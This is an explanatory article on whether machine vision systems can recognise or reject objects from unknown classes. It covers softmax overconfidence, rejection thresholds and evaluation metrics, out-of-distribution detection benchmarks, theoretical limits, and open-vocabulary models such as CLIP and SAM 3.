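# Can machines recognise objects they have never seen? Novel objects, unknown categories and the recognition of threats

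## What it means for a machine to recognise something new

Machine recognition uses software to identify what a camera, radar or other sensor has picked up. Most current systems use a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values. Engineers train it on examples that people have labelled, such as thousands of pictures marked "bus" or "truck", and adjust the values until the output agrees with the labels. A classifier gives one label to a whole image, while a detector labels each object in the image and draws a box around it. The labels usually come from a list drawn up beforehand. A category on that list is a known class, and one that appears in use but is not on the list is an unknown class.

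For years researchers built and tested nearly all such systems on the closed-set assumption that every input belongs to a known class. Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models*, credit a 2013 paper by Scheirer and others with spelling out this assumption and proposing open-set recognition as the alternative. An open-set system should sort members of the known classes correctly and reject members of unknown ones by answering "none of the known classes".

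### Kinds of novelty

A truck of a make that never appeared in the training pictures is a new example of a known class. The correct label is still "truck", and assigning it is a classifier's ordinary task. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a hot-dog detector, which should treat French and American hot dogs alike.

A truck seen under snow, from directly above or through a thermal camera is a known object in a new condition. Its label is the same, but the sensor data differ, sometimes so much that a system can no longer recognise it. Researchers call this covariate shift. Semantic shift occurs when an object belongs to an unknown class. For example, if a network can only answer bus, tank or truck, every answer it can give for a combine harvester is wrong. Wang, Vaze and Han (2024), in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection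 and Open-Set Recognition*, illustrate the difference with a car whose vision system learned to recognise other cars by day. A bicycle is a new category for this system, while at night the system will probably recognise familiar categories less well. The common term "out-of-distribution", meaning unlike the training data, covers both cases, so a claim that a system detects out-of-distribution inputs is hard to interpret without knowing which of the two its makers tested.

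An unfamiliar truck is a new example of a known class if the system's list of classes includes "truck". If the list instead names individual models, as it may in military work, and the truck's model is not among them, the truck belongs to an unknown class and the system should reject it.

Researchers disagree about what a system should do with a familiar object in unfamiliar conditions. The usual aim is to label the object correctly anyway, and on that view a system that raises an alarm whenever it snows is defective. But accuracy falls in unfamiliar conditions, and Wang and colleagues want systems that can both cope with a shift and flag it, although the two aims are in tension. Yang and colleagues call the detection of covariate shift controversial but make an exception for high-risk work such as medical imaging, where a model should perhaps refuse any input that departs from its training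 data. The remedy also depends on the kind of shift. An engineer might clean up a noisy image, as *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) points out, whereas other shifts call for discarding the input or retraining the model.

### How a closed-set classifier answers

The last step of a typical classifier is a formula called softmax. The network first computes one raw score for each known class, $z_1, \dots, z_N$. Softmax then converts the scores into shares of a whole:

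$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{e^{z_1} + e^{z_2} + \dots + e^{z_N}}$$

Suppose the network with the classes bus, tank and truck is given a photograph of a combine harvester, and its raw scores are 2 for bus, 5 for tank and 1 for truck. Raising $e$ (about 2.718) to those powers gives 7.4, 148.4 and 2.7, which add up to 158.5. Dividing each by the total gives 4.7% for bus, 93.6% for tank and 1.7% for truck, so the network outputs "tank".

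The network is working as designed. Its percentages must sum to 100 over the known classes, so it cannot express "none of these". Bendale and Boult (2015) observe in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* that this requirement makes no sense once unknown classes can occur. The 93.6% is therefore only the network's estimate for one class on the assumption that the object is a bus, a tank or a truck.

Two properties of the formula make the problem worse. First, only the gaps between the raw scores count, so subtracting 6 from each, to give −4, −1 and −5, leaves the percentages unchanged. A network that gives a combine harvester low scores for every class, as one might hope, can therefore give "tank" just as high a percentage as a network whose scores are all high. Second, exponentials grow quickly, and Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution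 Examples in Neural Networks*, attribute many overconfident answers to this. Lowering the raw score for tank from 5 to 3 would have reduced its share from about 94% to about 67%.

*Managing the unknown* (2023), a survey of the field, describes the same defect in spatial terms. A network reduces each image to a set of measurements, called features, and each possible combination of features can be pictured as a point on a map. A conventional classifier divides the entire map among the known classes, so the combine harvester always falls in a region assigned to one of them. The harvester is an invented case, but real ones are similar. *Open-Set Object Detection By Aligning Known Class Representations* (2024) includes pictures in which standard detectors label a goat as a cow.

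One fix is to add a fourth class called "other" and fill it with pictures of other things, which helps with the kinds of object the engineers thought to include. *Dropout Sampling for Robust Object Detection in Open-Set Conditions* (2017) uses the established terms, calling the negative examples in the training set "known unknowns" and the classes absent from it "unknown unknowns". Nobody can add examples of unknown unknowns to the training set, because their classes would then no longer be absent from it.

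Newer systems still rely on a list, but a more flexible one. A vision-language model is trained on images together with text, so that it can match images with words or describe them. An open-vocabulary detector finds objects named in a text query, including names it was not specifically trained to detect. The user can change the query at will, but, as Miller and colleagues stress, it is still a finite list, and the model has the same problem as the three-class network when an object is not on it.

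### Rejection by threshold

The simplest way to let a classifier reject an object is to set a threshold on its confidence, the score attached to its answer. The system gives its label if the score is above the threshold and otherwise returns "unknown". With a threshold of 90%, the system still labels the combine harvester a tank. Raising the threshold to 95% would reject the harvester, but it would also reject any real tank that scored 94%.

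A model's confidence may not match how often it is right. Engineers can calibrate a model so that about 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are correct. However, calibration uses examples of the known classes, so the match is not guaranteed for objects outside them.

Thresholding is also flawed in principle. Bendale and Boult describe it as rejecting uncertain predictions, which is not the same as rejecting unknown classes. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) take this criticism further in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. Low confidence means that no label scores far above the rest, which can happen even with a familiar object. Suppose a truck stands half hidden behind a bus and the raw scores are 4 for bus, 1 for tank and 4 for truck. Softmax gives 49%, 2% and 49%. A 90% threshold rejects this ordinary truck but accepts the combine harvester. No threshold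 would get both right, because the model's confidence is higher for the harvester.

A model is most likely to mistake an unknown object for a known one when the object resembles a known class. *Known Meets Unknown* (Zhao, Fang and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to training only on known classes, which does nothing to lower the model's confidence when an unknown object shares features with those classes. Better scores than the softmax percentage catch more of these cases, but any score needs a cut-off.

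To judge a cut-off one has to count. Suppose a test contains 1,000 objects from known classes and 100 from unknown ones, and the engineers choose a threshold that accepts 950 of the known. It may still accept 50 of the unknown:

| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known objects | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Unknown objects | 50 | 50 | 100 |

Recall is the share of the real cases that a system finds. Here the system accepts 950 of 1,000 known objects, so recall is 95%. Precision is the share of its detections that are correct. Of the 1,000 objects that the system accepted, 950 were known, so precision is also 95%. Both figures are high even though the system accepted half of the unknown objects under the name of something else. The false acceptance rate measures this failure. It is the share of unknown objects that the system accepts, here 50 of 100, or 50%. Researchers commonly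 report it at the threshold where the system accepts 95% of known objects, and call it "FPR at 95% TPR". Liang, Li and Srikant (2017) define it this way in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, and *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) still uses the same definition.

The same results look worse when the task is to find unknown objects. If each rejection counts as an alarm, the system raised 100 alarms, of which 50 were right, so its precision is 50%. It caught 50 of the 100 unknown objects, so its recall is also 50%. The headline figure has dropped from 95% to 50%, although the threshold and the objects are the same as before. Readers therefore need to know what counted as a hit to interpret a precision figure.

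Precision also depends on how common unknown objects are. If the test had included 10,000 of them instead of 100, and the system had still accepted half, it would have made 5,000 wrong acceptances alongside its 950 correct ones. Precision would have fallen to 16%, while the false acceptance rate would have stayed at 50%. For a system that mostly encounters objects not on its list, the 16% is the more informative figure.

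A further measure, AUROC, avoids choosing a threshold. It is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots true acceptances against false ones at every possible threshold, and it equals the probability that a randomly chosen known object scores higher than a randomly chosen unknown one. A score that carries no information gets 50%, and a perfect one gets 100%. AUROC is convenient for comparing methods, but a system in use must have a threshold, and it can perform poorly at that threshold despite a respectable AUROC. In the worked case, half of the unknown objects pass, yet the AUROC would be about 88% if the scores of known and unknown objects both followed bell curves of equal width. That counts as "good" under a rule of thumb from Hendrycks and Gimpel, which covers values from 80% to 90% and which they themselves call debatable.

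None of these measures shows whether the label is correct. A system may correctly accept a bus as a known object but call it a truck, so researchers report ordinary accuracy on the known classes separately.

### Noticing, doubting, naming, judging

So far the object has been in plain view and has only needed a name. A working system must also detect that an object is present, tell whether it is unfamiliar and, in some uses, judge whether it is a threat. A system can have any one of these four abilities, including naming, without the others.

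A classifier only has to label the image it is given, but a detector must first find the objects in an image, so it can miss one without producing a wrong label. According to *Detecting the unknown in Object Detection* (2022), current detectors treat an unknown object either as a known class or as background. They treat it as background because people box only the objects of interest in the training images, and the detector learns to ignore everything else. *Rethinking Open-Set Object Detection* (2022) separates two aims that earlier work had conflated. One is to keep unknown objects from interfering with the detection of known ones, which a detector can do by ignoring the unknown objects. The other is to find the unknown objects and mark them as unknown. Pursuing the second aim can lead a detector to mark an "unknown" where there is no object, as the method in the goat-and-cow paper sometimes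 does.

A machine can be good at naming known objects and still fail to notice that an object is new. Li and colleagues give the example of a model trained only to tell trucks from cars. It learns the features that separate the two, but nothing in its training teaches it what separates both from a dog. If a dog shares a feature that the model uses to identify trucks, the model may classify it as a truck with high confidence.

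A system can detect that an object is unfamiliar without being able to name it. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2022) note in *Towards Open-Set Object Detection and Discovery* that open-set detectors label everything they reject as "unknown", so a fallen tree and a missile launcher would get the same label. Sorting these objects into categories is a separate task that a person usually does. Designers have to decide what the system should do in the meantime. A driverless car might warn its passenger and hand over the controls, but this works only if someone is there with enough time to take them.

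Judging whether an object is a threat differs most from the other tasks, because it depends on much that the object's appearance doesn't show. Two tanks of the same model belong to the same class even when one is the enemy's and the other is friendly. A tank may be burnt out, or its crew may be surrendering. A truck may carry flour or rockets. Naming an object correctly therefore does little to establish whether it is dangerous, and sometimes a name is not even necessary. Something closing fast on a ship on a collision course is dangerous whatever it is, and a radar can measure its speed and course without identifying it. An unknown object may be harmless, like the combine harvester, or deadly, like a new type of attack drone.

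In military use, automatic target recognition is software that detects and classifies military objects in sensor data. A target profile is the set of sensor characteristics that a weapon uses to identify something to attack, such as a certain heat signature combined with a certain shape. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. It does this by comparing its sensor readings with the profile, so its designers and users have to decide in advance whether every object that will match is a threat. If a combine harvester produces readings like a tank's, the weapon attacks it unless the profile or a further check excludes it.

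## Image classifiers asked to say "none of these"

Since about 2013, researchers have run versions of the same experiment on image classifiers. They take a network trained on a fixed list of classes, give it a mix of images from those classes and images from outside them, and look for a number they can use to tell the two apart. They have proposed dozens of such numbers.

### Open space and OpenMax

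Walter Scheirer and colleagues began by defining the fault. In *Toward Open Set Recognition* (2013) they gave the name "open space" to the parts of a classifier's map of features that lie far from every training example, where an ordinary classifier hands out labels all the same. Open-space risk is the fraction of the territory labelled "truck", say, that lies in open space. Training should keep this fraction small and still get the labelled examples right, so Scheirer and colleagues minimised a weighted sum:

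$$R_O(f) + \lambda R_E(f)$$

Here $f$ is the classifier, $R_O$ its open-space risk, $R_E$ its error on labelled examples, and $\lambda$ the weight on that error. Without the error term, the best classifier would reject nearly everything.

A standard linear classifier draws one flat boundary and labels everything on one side of it a truck, however far away. Scheirer and colleagues added a second, parallel boundary beyond the truck examples and applied the label only to the region between them. This was a modest start, because that region still extends without limit alongside the boundaries and so contains plenty of open space.

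Territory is awkward to measure once the map has thousands of dimensions. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, adapt the idea by counting objects instead. If $U$ is the share of unknown objects that a system accepts and $K$ the share of known objects that it accepts, then

$$R_O = \frac{U}{U + K}$$

The system in the earlier worked example accepted 50% of unknown objects and 95% of known ones, so its risk is 0.50/1.45, or about 34%. If it rejected every unknown object, its risk would be zero.

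Bendale and Boult carried the idea over to neural networks with OpenMax, which replaces softmax and adds an output for "unknown". To get a typical pattern for each class, engineers average the raw scores of the training images that the network labels correctly. They then fit a Weibull curve, a standard statistical model of extreme values, to the distances of the training images furthest from that pattern. OpenMax uses the curve to convert a new image's distance from the pattern into a probability that the image is too far out to belong to the class. It removes that fraction of the class's raw score, uses the removed amount as the raw score for "unknown", and applies softmax to all the scores, including the new one.

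The combine harvester had raw scores of 2 for bus, 5 for tank and 1 for truck. If it lies so far from the typical tank that the curve gives 80%, OpenMax moves 4 of the 5 points from "tank" to "unknown". The scores become 4 for unknown, 2 for bus, 1 for tank and 1 for truck, and softmax gives "unknown" 81%. But if the harvester's scores match the typical tank's, the curve gives a small fraction and the answer is still "tank". In practice OpenMax adjusts several of the leading classes, not only the first.

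### Scores from the raw outputs

Most later methods leave the trained network unchanged and compute a score from its outputs. This work is now usually called out-of-distribution detection. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era* (Miyai, 2025) reports that some neighbouring fields have merged or become less active.

Three of the scores need only the raw outputs $z_1, \dots, z_N$:

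$$s_{\text{softmax}} = \max_i p_i \qquad s_{\text{logit}} = \max_i z_i \qquad s_{\text{energy}} = \log \sum_i e^{z_i}$$

In each case the system rejects an image whose score falls below the threshold. Maximum softmax probability measures how clearly one class beats the others. The maximum logit (a logit is a raw score) measures how strongly the network responds for its best class. The energy score adds up the responses for all classes, although the largest dominates the sum. The original definition of energy has the opposite sign, so familiar images have low energy.

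A short identity connects them: $\log s_{\text{softmax}} = s_{\text{logit}} - s_{\text{energy}}$. The subtraction cancels the overall level of the raw scores, which is exactly what the other two measures keep. The invented examples from the previous section show when this matters:

| Object | Raw scores (bus, tank, truck) | Softmax | Max logit | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck half hidden behind a bus | 4, 1, 4 | 49% | 4 | 4.7 |
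| Harvester, weak response | −4, −1, −5 | 94% | −1 | −0.9 |
| Harvester, strong response | 2, 5, 1 | 94% | 5 | 5.1 |

Softmax gives the real truck a lower score than either harvester. Maximum logit and energy both score the truck above the harvester with the weak response, so a threshold of 2 would accept the truck and reject that harvester. Neither measure can separate the truck from the harvester with the strong response by rejecting only the harvester, because that harvester scores higher than the truck on all three measures.

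Both kinds of error occur with real images. The usual benchmark is ImageNet-1K, which has 1.2 million training images in 1,000 classes. Many of the photographs contain objects from more than one class, which can reasonably leave a network uncertain between labels. Li and colleagues compared such pictures with images of unknown classes, and the scores separated them with an AUROC of only about 60%. They also found that networks were as confident about unknown images of striped textures as about known objects, and every score they tried separated the two about as well as chance. Across 14 networks, scores of this family accepted an average of more than 60% of unknown images when the threshold was set to accept 95% of known ones.

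### Distances and outlier examples

Another family of scores uses the network's features, the measurements it computes just before the raw scores. The Mahalanobis score finds the class whose average lies nearest to the image, with a distance that allows for normal variation:

$$d(x) = \min_c \, (\phi(x) - \mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (\phi(x) - \mu_c)$$

Here $\phi(x)$ is the features of image $x$, $\mu_c$ is the average features of class $c$, and $\Sigma$ describes how features vary around their class averages. Suppose one feature typically varies by 4 units among trucks and another by 1, independently. An image that differs from the truck average by 4 units in only the first feature gets a squared distance of 1, while the same difference in only the second gives 16.

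The nearest-neighbour score is the distance from the new image's features to those of the $k$-th closest training image. It uses no averages and requires no assumption about the shape of a class, but the system has to store the features of its training images and search through them.

How well a distance score detects new objects depends on the features used to compute it. Li and colleagues trained a small network on pictures of aeroplanes, cats and trucks until it was 95% accurate, then tested it on pictures of dogs. The dogs' features almost entirely overlapped with the cats', and the Mahalanobis score separated the dogs from the known classes with an AUROC of 53.7%, barely better than guessing.

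The obvious remedy is to show the network some unknown objects during training. Outlier exposure does this by adding a second term to the quantity that training minimises:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{known}}\,[\ell(f(x), y)] + \alpha \, \mathbb{E}_{\text{outliers}}\,[\ell(f(x'), u)]$$

The first term is the ordinary penalty $\ell$ for getting the label $y$ of a known image wrong. The second term, weighted by $\alpha$, penalises the network for any output on an outlier $x'$ other than $u$, an even split over all classes. A network with three classes therefore learns to assign each one a probability of 33% for an outlier.

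Outlier exposure works for unknown objects that resemble the outliers used in training. Zhang and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes, with outliers similar to one of the test collections. On unknown classes close to the known ones, it reached an AUROC of 88.3%, against 80.3% for plain softmax, and beat every other method. On more distant unknowns it reached 81.4%, less than several methods that had used no outliers. Li and colleagues also found that outlier exposure lowered a network's accuracy on familiar objects in unfamiliar conditions by more than 10%.

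An extra class called "other" has the same limitation. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as its examples of "other". It correctly put bottles and cans under "other" but failed to put hamsters and mice there, which are closer to porcupines than to cups.

Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, measured how much of the benefit carries over from one collection of unknown images to another. They fitted detectors using sample unknowns, then tested each one on new images from a collection used in the fitting and on images from a collection left out. With a simple linear detector on ImageNet, the AUROC was 98.9% on the familiar collection and 91.7% on the other. On CIFAR-100 it dropped from 94.5% to 74.7%, below the 80.8% achieved by a score fitted without any unknown images. The detector had mostly learned to recognise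 a particular collection. The paper also found that engineers can safely follow the common practice of using a designated set of unknowns to choose a single constant.

### Near and far unknowns

By 2022 researchers had developed many methods but had tested them on different images. *OpenOOD* (2022) compared them on the same images. It also distinguished near unknowns, which differ from the known classes only in category, from far unknowns, which are also a visibly different kind of image. For a network that classifies animals, a dog breed missing from its list would be a near unknown, and a handwritten digit would be a far one.

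The version by Zhang and colleagues covers about 40 methods. Its largest test takes 45,000 ImageNet images as the known objects. The near unknowns are SSB-hard, with 49,000 images in 980 categories, and NINCO, with 5,879 images that its makers selected by hand. The far unknowns come from three collections: photographs of plants, textures, and a mixed set of everyday pictures. These are the AUROC figures for one widely used network, ResNet-50:

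| Score | Near unknowns | Far unknowns |
|---|---|---|
| OpenMax | 74.8% | 89.3% |
| Maximum softmax | 76.0% | 85.2% |
| Maximum logit | 76.5% | 89.6% |
| Energy | 75.9% | 89.5% |
| Mahalanobis | 55.4% | 74.3% |
| Nearest neighbour | 71.1% | 90.2% |
| ASH | 78.2% | 95.7% |

ASH alters the network's internal activity before computing an energy-style score. On near unknowns, it improves by about two points on plain softmax, the oldest and simplest method after OpenMax. At 76%, a randomly chosen near unknown still outscores a randomly chosen known image about one time in four. Zhang and colleagues got the best result on near unknowns, 82.2%, by combining ASH with a training method that varies the pictures.

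Near unknowns are harder than far ones on ImageNet partly by definition. ImageNet has so many classes that Zhang and colleagues could not easily say which unknowns were close to them in meaning, so they grouped the collections by how hard they were for existing methods. On the smaller tests the grouping follows content, and the gap shrinks or disappears. With a network trained on the ten classes of CIFAR-10, softmax reached 88.0% on near unknowns and 90.7% on far ones, which include handwritten digits and house numbers. With CIFAR-100 the far unknowns were the harder group, at 77.8% against 80.3%, so a network does not necessarily give a low score to an object that looks utterly foreign to a person.

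There is also no best score to recommend. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports ImageNet results in which the Mahalanobis score ranges from 89.8% on textures to 48.5% on SSB-hard, slightly worse than guessing. Changing the network can reverse the ranking. In one test in *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026), Mahalanobis reached 79.0% on near unknowns and energy only 62.4%, roughly the opposite of the ResNet-50 result. *Don't Replace, Complement* (2026) reports that on a newer network, ConvNeXt-B, the energy score fell to 52.6% even on far unknowns, while plain softmax reached 82.3%. An engineer can test scores on unknown objects to find which one suits a given network, but the choice is reliable only to the extent that those objects resemble the ones the system will meet.

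The hardest recent test uses images from ImageNet. Human annotators had recently rechecked all 50,000 of its validation images and could not assign 2,597 to any of the 1,000 classes. Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) examined these images in *Fi-ImageNet-1k* and found 655 that clearly showed something outside those classes. One showed a Denison barb, a freshwater fish, which ImageNet had labelled an electric ray. In just over half of the 655, the object was closely related to the labelled class, such as another breed or a nearly identical instrument.

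Rozumnyi and colleagues tried 21 scores on eight networks trained or adapted on ImageNet. With the threshold set to keep 95% of known images, the best combination accepted 64.4% of the unknown ones. For ResNet-50 the best available score still accepted 80.2%. These figures describe exceptionally good look-alikes, since each picture had already passed a human check when ImageNet was built, and they say little about how often a system would meet such objects. They do show that more than a decade of larger networks and cleverer scores has not solved the problem of close resemblance. (Readers who compare benchmarks should know that Zhang and colleagues count unknown images as the positives. Their "FPR at 95% TPR" is therefore the share of known images rejected when the system catches 95% of the unknown.)

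All these tests show the known objects in ordinary photographs. Zhang and colleagues also ran a version that added blurred and otherwise corrupted pictures, drawings and newly collected photographs of the known classes, all of which the system should accept. The softmax score's AUROC on near unknowns fell from 76.0% to 60.8%, because the change of style also lowered the scores of familiar objects. Xiang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *OpenHAIV*, report a larger fall for a classifier of remote-sensing images. After a shift to aerial images, its softmax score's AUROC fell from 88.4% to 54.4% on near unknowns and from 93.9% to 56.9% on far unknowns. In such conditions an operator can infer almost nothing from a low score about whether the object is new.

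### Do better classifiers reject better?

*Open-Set Recognition: A Good Closed-Set Classifier Is All You Need* (2022) reports a strong correlation between a network's accuracy on its known classes and its ability to reject unknown ones. Vaze and colleagues improved the ordinary training of a network, and its plain softmax score then matched the best specialised methods on several benchmarks. If the pattern held generally, improving classifiers would be enough to improve rejection.

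Higher accuracy does go with better rejection when the changes to a single network are small. Zhang and colleagues trained ResNet-50 with a standard recipe and with six others that vary the training pictures. The least accurate version, at 74.7%, was also the worst at rejecting near unknowns by softmax, and the most accurate, at 77.6%, was the best. The differences in rejection were slight, though, with AUROCs between 75.8% and 77.5%.

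The pattern does not hold between networks. Zhang and colleagues expected two transformers, a newer type of network, to reject better than ResNet-50 because they were about five points more accurate. They found no clear advantage and suspected that the scores were too closely tailored to the older type. Xiong, Xu and Yao (2025), in *Diagnosing Pretrained Models for Out-of-distribution Detection*, found that the later versions of the models in torchvision, a standard software library, are more accurate than the earlier ones but markedly worse at rejection. They traced the decline to the training recipes, which affected the maximum logits of known and unknown images, and proposed fixes for use during and after training.

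For rejecting unknown objects, a network's knowledge beyond its list of classes seems to matter more than its accuracy. Zhang and colleagues added a simple classifier for the ImageNet classes to DINOv2, a network trained on a very large number of unlabelled images. It did better than a comparable network trained only on labelled ImageNet pictures, both at classifying and in every test of rejection. A network that learns without a list has to represent more than the differences between listed classes, which may be why it copes better with unlisted objects. The networks tested by Rozumnyi and colleagues included DINOv2's larger successor, DINOv3, which achieved the 64.4%.

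### When refusing pays

Where to put the threshold depends on what mistakes cost. C. K. Chow gave the classic answer in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970). Suppose that a wrong label costs $c_e$, a refusal costs $c_r$ and a correct label costs nothing. If the best label is right with probability $p$, giving it costs $(1-p)c_e$ on average. Refusing is cheaper when this exceeds $c_r$, which happens when

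$$p < 1 - \frac{c_r}{c_e}$$

If a wrong label is five times as harmful as a refusal, the system should answer only when it is at least 80% likely to be right. If a wrong label is twenty times as harmful, the threshold is 95%. No other rule results in less harm on average, provided $p$ is the true probability of being right.

Softmax divides all the probability among the known classes, so it leaves out the chance that the object belongs to an unknown one. If $q$ is the probability that an object with this appearance belongs to an unknown class, the label is right with probability $(1-q)p$, where $p$ is the label's softmax probability. Suppose a wrong label is ten times as bad as a refusal, so that the threshold is 90%, and the network gives the harvester 93.6% for "tank". Under Chow's rule, the network should answer. But if 30% of the objects with this appearance belong to unknown classes,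 "tank" is right only 65.5% of the time, and answering is on average about 3.4 times as bad as refusing.

Putting $(1-q)p$ in place of $p$ would repair the rule, if anyone knew $q$. Bayes' theorem shows what that would take:

$$q = \frac{\pi\, g_U(x)}{\pi\, g_U(x) + (1-\pi)\, g_K(x)}$$

Here $\pi$ is the share of unknown objects among all the objects the system receives, and $g_U(x)$ and $g_K(x)$ are how often unknown and known objects look like $x$. Training examples can give an estimate of $g_K$ but contain no information about $\pi$ or $g_U$, so collecting more of them or calibrating on them would not help.

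### Can a network learn to reject?

In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), Fang and colleagues asked whether a learner could manage without that information. They called the problem learnable if, as the number of known examples grows, the learner's average error approaches that of the best rule available to it, whatever unknown classes turn up. They proved that no learner can do this, except in trivial cases, if the unknown classes can be anything.

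One obstacle is that known and unknown classes can overlap. Suppose that white vans are a known class, ambulances are unknown, and the two look identical from behind. Whether a classifier should accept a rear view depends on how common ambulances are, which it cannot learn from pictures of vans, however many it sees. The theorems rule out a general guarantee, but success is still possible under restrictions, for instance when known and unknown inputs never coincide, the number of possible inputs is finite, and the learner has a rich enough set of rules to choose from. How well a given system handles the objects it actually encounters has to be tested separately.

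In a 2022 paper, Thomas Dietterich and Alex Guyer proposed the familiarity hypothesis to explain why the scores work as well as they do. It holds that a low score reflects the absence of features the network has learned, not the presence of new ones. A network trained on buses, tanks and trucks might give a giraffe low raw scores because the animal lacks wheels and flat metal sides, while its neck and spots have no effect. If they are right, an image that shows a familiar object next to a new one would still score high because it contains plenty of familiar features, and the new object would go unnoticed. A known object that is blurred or half hidden would lose some of its familiar features and look new. The fall in performance that Zhang and colleagues measured with corrupted pictures fits this account but does not prove it.

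Li and colleagues go further and argue that the whole approach is misconceived. They say that softmax confidence and the other scores computed from the raw outputs reflect doubt about which known label applies, while distances measure only whether the features are unusual. Neither quantity is the probability that the object comes from outside the known classes, and they argue that no adjustment to the formulas will make either one measure it.

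To find out how much of the error was unavoidable, Li and colleagues trained an "oracle", a simple classifier that learned from the features of both known and unknown images. No real system would have that advantage. Even the oracle could not fully separate the two groups on the hardest collections, so the features lacked some of the necessary information. A larger part of the Mahalanobis score's error came from giving weight to features that were irrelevant to the distinction. When they kept only the most useful directions in the features, the score's AUROC rose by more than 10 points on average. But the directions that helped with one collection of unknowns hurt with others, so nobody could have picked them in advance.

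They also reject two remedies that look more principled. One is to train several networks and treat disagreement among them as a sign of novelty. With enough training data, the networks come to agree on unknown objects as well as known ones, so the signal fades as the system improves. The other is to model how common each kind of input is among the known data and reject whatever is rare. Li and colleagues give a small counterexample in which the known data follow a bell curve centred on 0 and the unknown data follow one of the same width centred on 2. A perfect model of the known data rejects values far from 0 on either side, and its AUROC is about 86%. A badly wrong model, centred far to the left, gives lower scores to values further to the right. Its AUROC is 92% because the unknown data lie to the right, so a less accurate model of the known data can be better at rejecting unknown data.

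A score can be useful without measuring the right quantity, as a thermometer helps a doctor who wants to know about infection, and AUROCs above 90% on far unknowns are worth having. In the oracle experiment, missing information caused an error of only a little over 5% for the largest network that Li and colleagues tested, on a difficult collection of near unknowns. Most of what a detector would need was therefore present in the features, and better ways of reading them may recover some of it. *Don't Replace, Complement* reports that adding a signal of this kind raised the near-unknown AUROC of softmax on ConvNeXt-B from 78.3% to 82.6%, and that of the best score in the comparison from 83.0% to 85.0%. Xiong and colleagues also attribute part of the trouble to training recipes, which engineers can change.

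Li and colleagues object that the right features depend on the unknown objects. Gains of a few points do not answer that objection, and Lee and Kang's results support it. Li and colleagues agree that training on more classes and more varied data generally helps, and that an "anything else" class can work where engineers can collect representative examples of what will turn up. They consider collecting such examples unrealistic for autonomous driving, where the unexpected object is different each time.

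## Models that find objects from a written description

Vision-language models learn from hundreds of millions or billions of captioned pictures from the internet, so few everyday objects are entirely new to them. This considerably reduces the problem of unknown classes. Whether it removes the problem depends on what a user asks the models to find and how often that object appeared in the pictures.

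### Matching a picture with a phrase

The best-known model of this kind is CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. It consists of two networks. One converts a picture into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, and the other converts a phrase into a list of the same length. Each embedding can be pictured as an arrow in a space with hundreds of dimensions. The similarity between picture $x$ and phrase $c$ is the cosine of the angle between their arrows, $u_x$ and $v_c$:

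$$s(x,c) = \frac{u_x \cdot v_c}{\|u_x\|\,\|v_c\|}$$

It equals 1 when the arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

During training, the model receives a batch of pictures and their captions, and it must pick out the right caption for each picture. Each correction turns the arrows for a picture and its own caption towards each other, and turns the arrows for mismatched pairs apart. Nobody draws up a list of classes, so the model learns a direction for "combine harvester" only because people have put captioned photographs of combine harvesters online.

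To classify a picture, the user types in some phrases and the model chooses the most similar one. Suppose a photograph of a combine harvester has a similarity of 0.19 to "bus", 0.24 to "tank" and 0.22 to "truck". CLIP multiplies these values by about 100 before it applies softmax, which gives "tank" 88%. If the user adds the phrase "combine harvester" and its similarity is 0.31, the new phrase gets 99.9%, which corrects the error without any new training pictures.

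Lin, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *OODBench*, derive what the score of an ideally trained model would measure:

$$f(x,c) = \tau \log \frac{p(c \mid x)}{p(c)} + b(x)$$

The fraction compares how often the phrase goes with this picture to how often it occurs overall, $\tau$ is a constant, and $b(x)$ depends only on the picture. Because $b(x)$ is the same for every phrase, it doesn't affect comparisons between phrases for one picture, but it does affect comparisons between pictures. A score of 0.25 for one photograph may indicate a stronger match than 0.25 for another, which makes it hard to set a single threshold for all pictures.

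### Finding objects without training boxes

An open-vocabulary detector applies the same comparison to parts of a picture. A typical design proposes regions that might contain an object, computes an embedding for each region, and compares it with the user's phrases. Engineers train the detector on boxes that people have drawn around objects of some categories. Because phrases and pictures share one embedding space, the detector can also search for categories that had no boxes in the training data.

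This transfer works in small research models, but weakly. In *OOVDet*, Su, Huang and Chen (2026) trained a detector on boxes for ten everyday categories and gave it five more by name only. Its average precision, which combines precision and recall over all thresholds into one figure, was 79.3% for the ten categories with boxes and 21.4% for the five without. On a larger set, with twenty categories of each kind, the figures were 51.2% and 15.9%.

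Larger models trained on far more data do much better. *SAM 3* (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025) describes a model from Meta that takes a short noun phrase, such as "yellow school bus", and outlines every matching object in a picture or short video. Its main training set has 5.2 million pictures and 4 million different phrases. Meta could label so many because other AI models proposed the phrases and checked most of the outlines, leaving people to correct the difficult cases. A further set, labelled without people, adds 38 million phrases.

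LVIS is a collection of pictures with about 1,200 categories, many of them rare. Without training on LVIS, SAM 3 reached an average precision of 48.8%, against 38.5% for the best earlier system. Carion and colleagues also built a benchmark with 207,000 different phrases, more than fifty times as many as any earlier one, and there SAM 3 at least doubled the scores of its competitors. By Meta's own estimate, it reached roughly three-quarters of human performance. It processes a picture containing more than a hundred objects in 30 milliseconds on a high-end chip. A model like this is a large advance on any classifier in the previous section for objects that most people could name but an engineer would never have thought to list.

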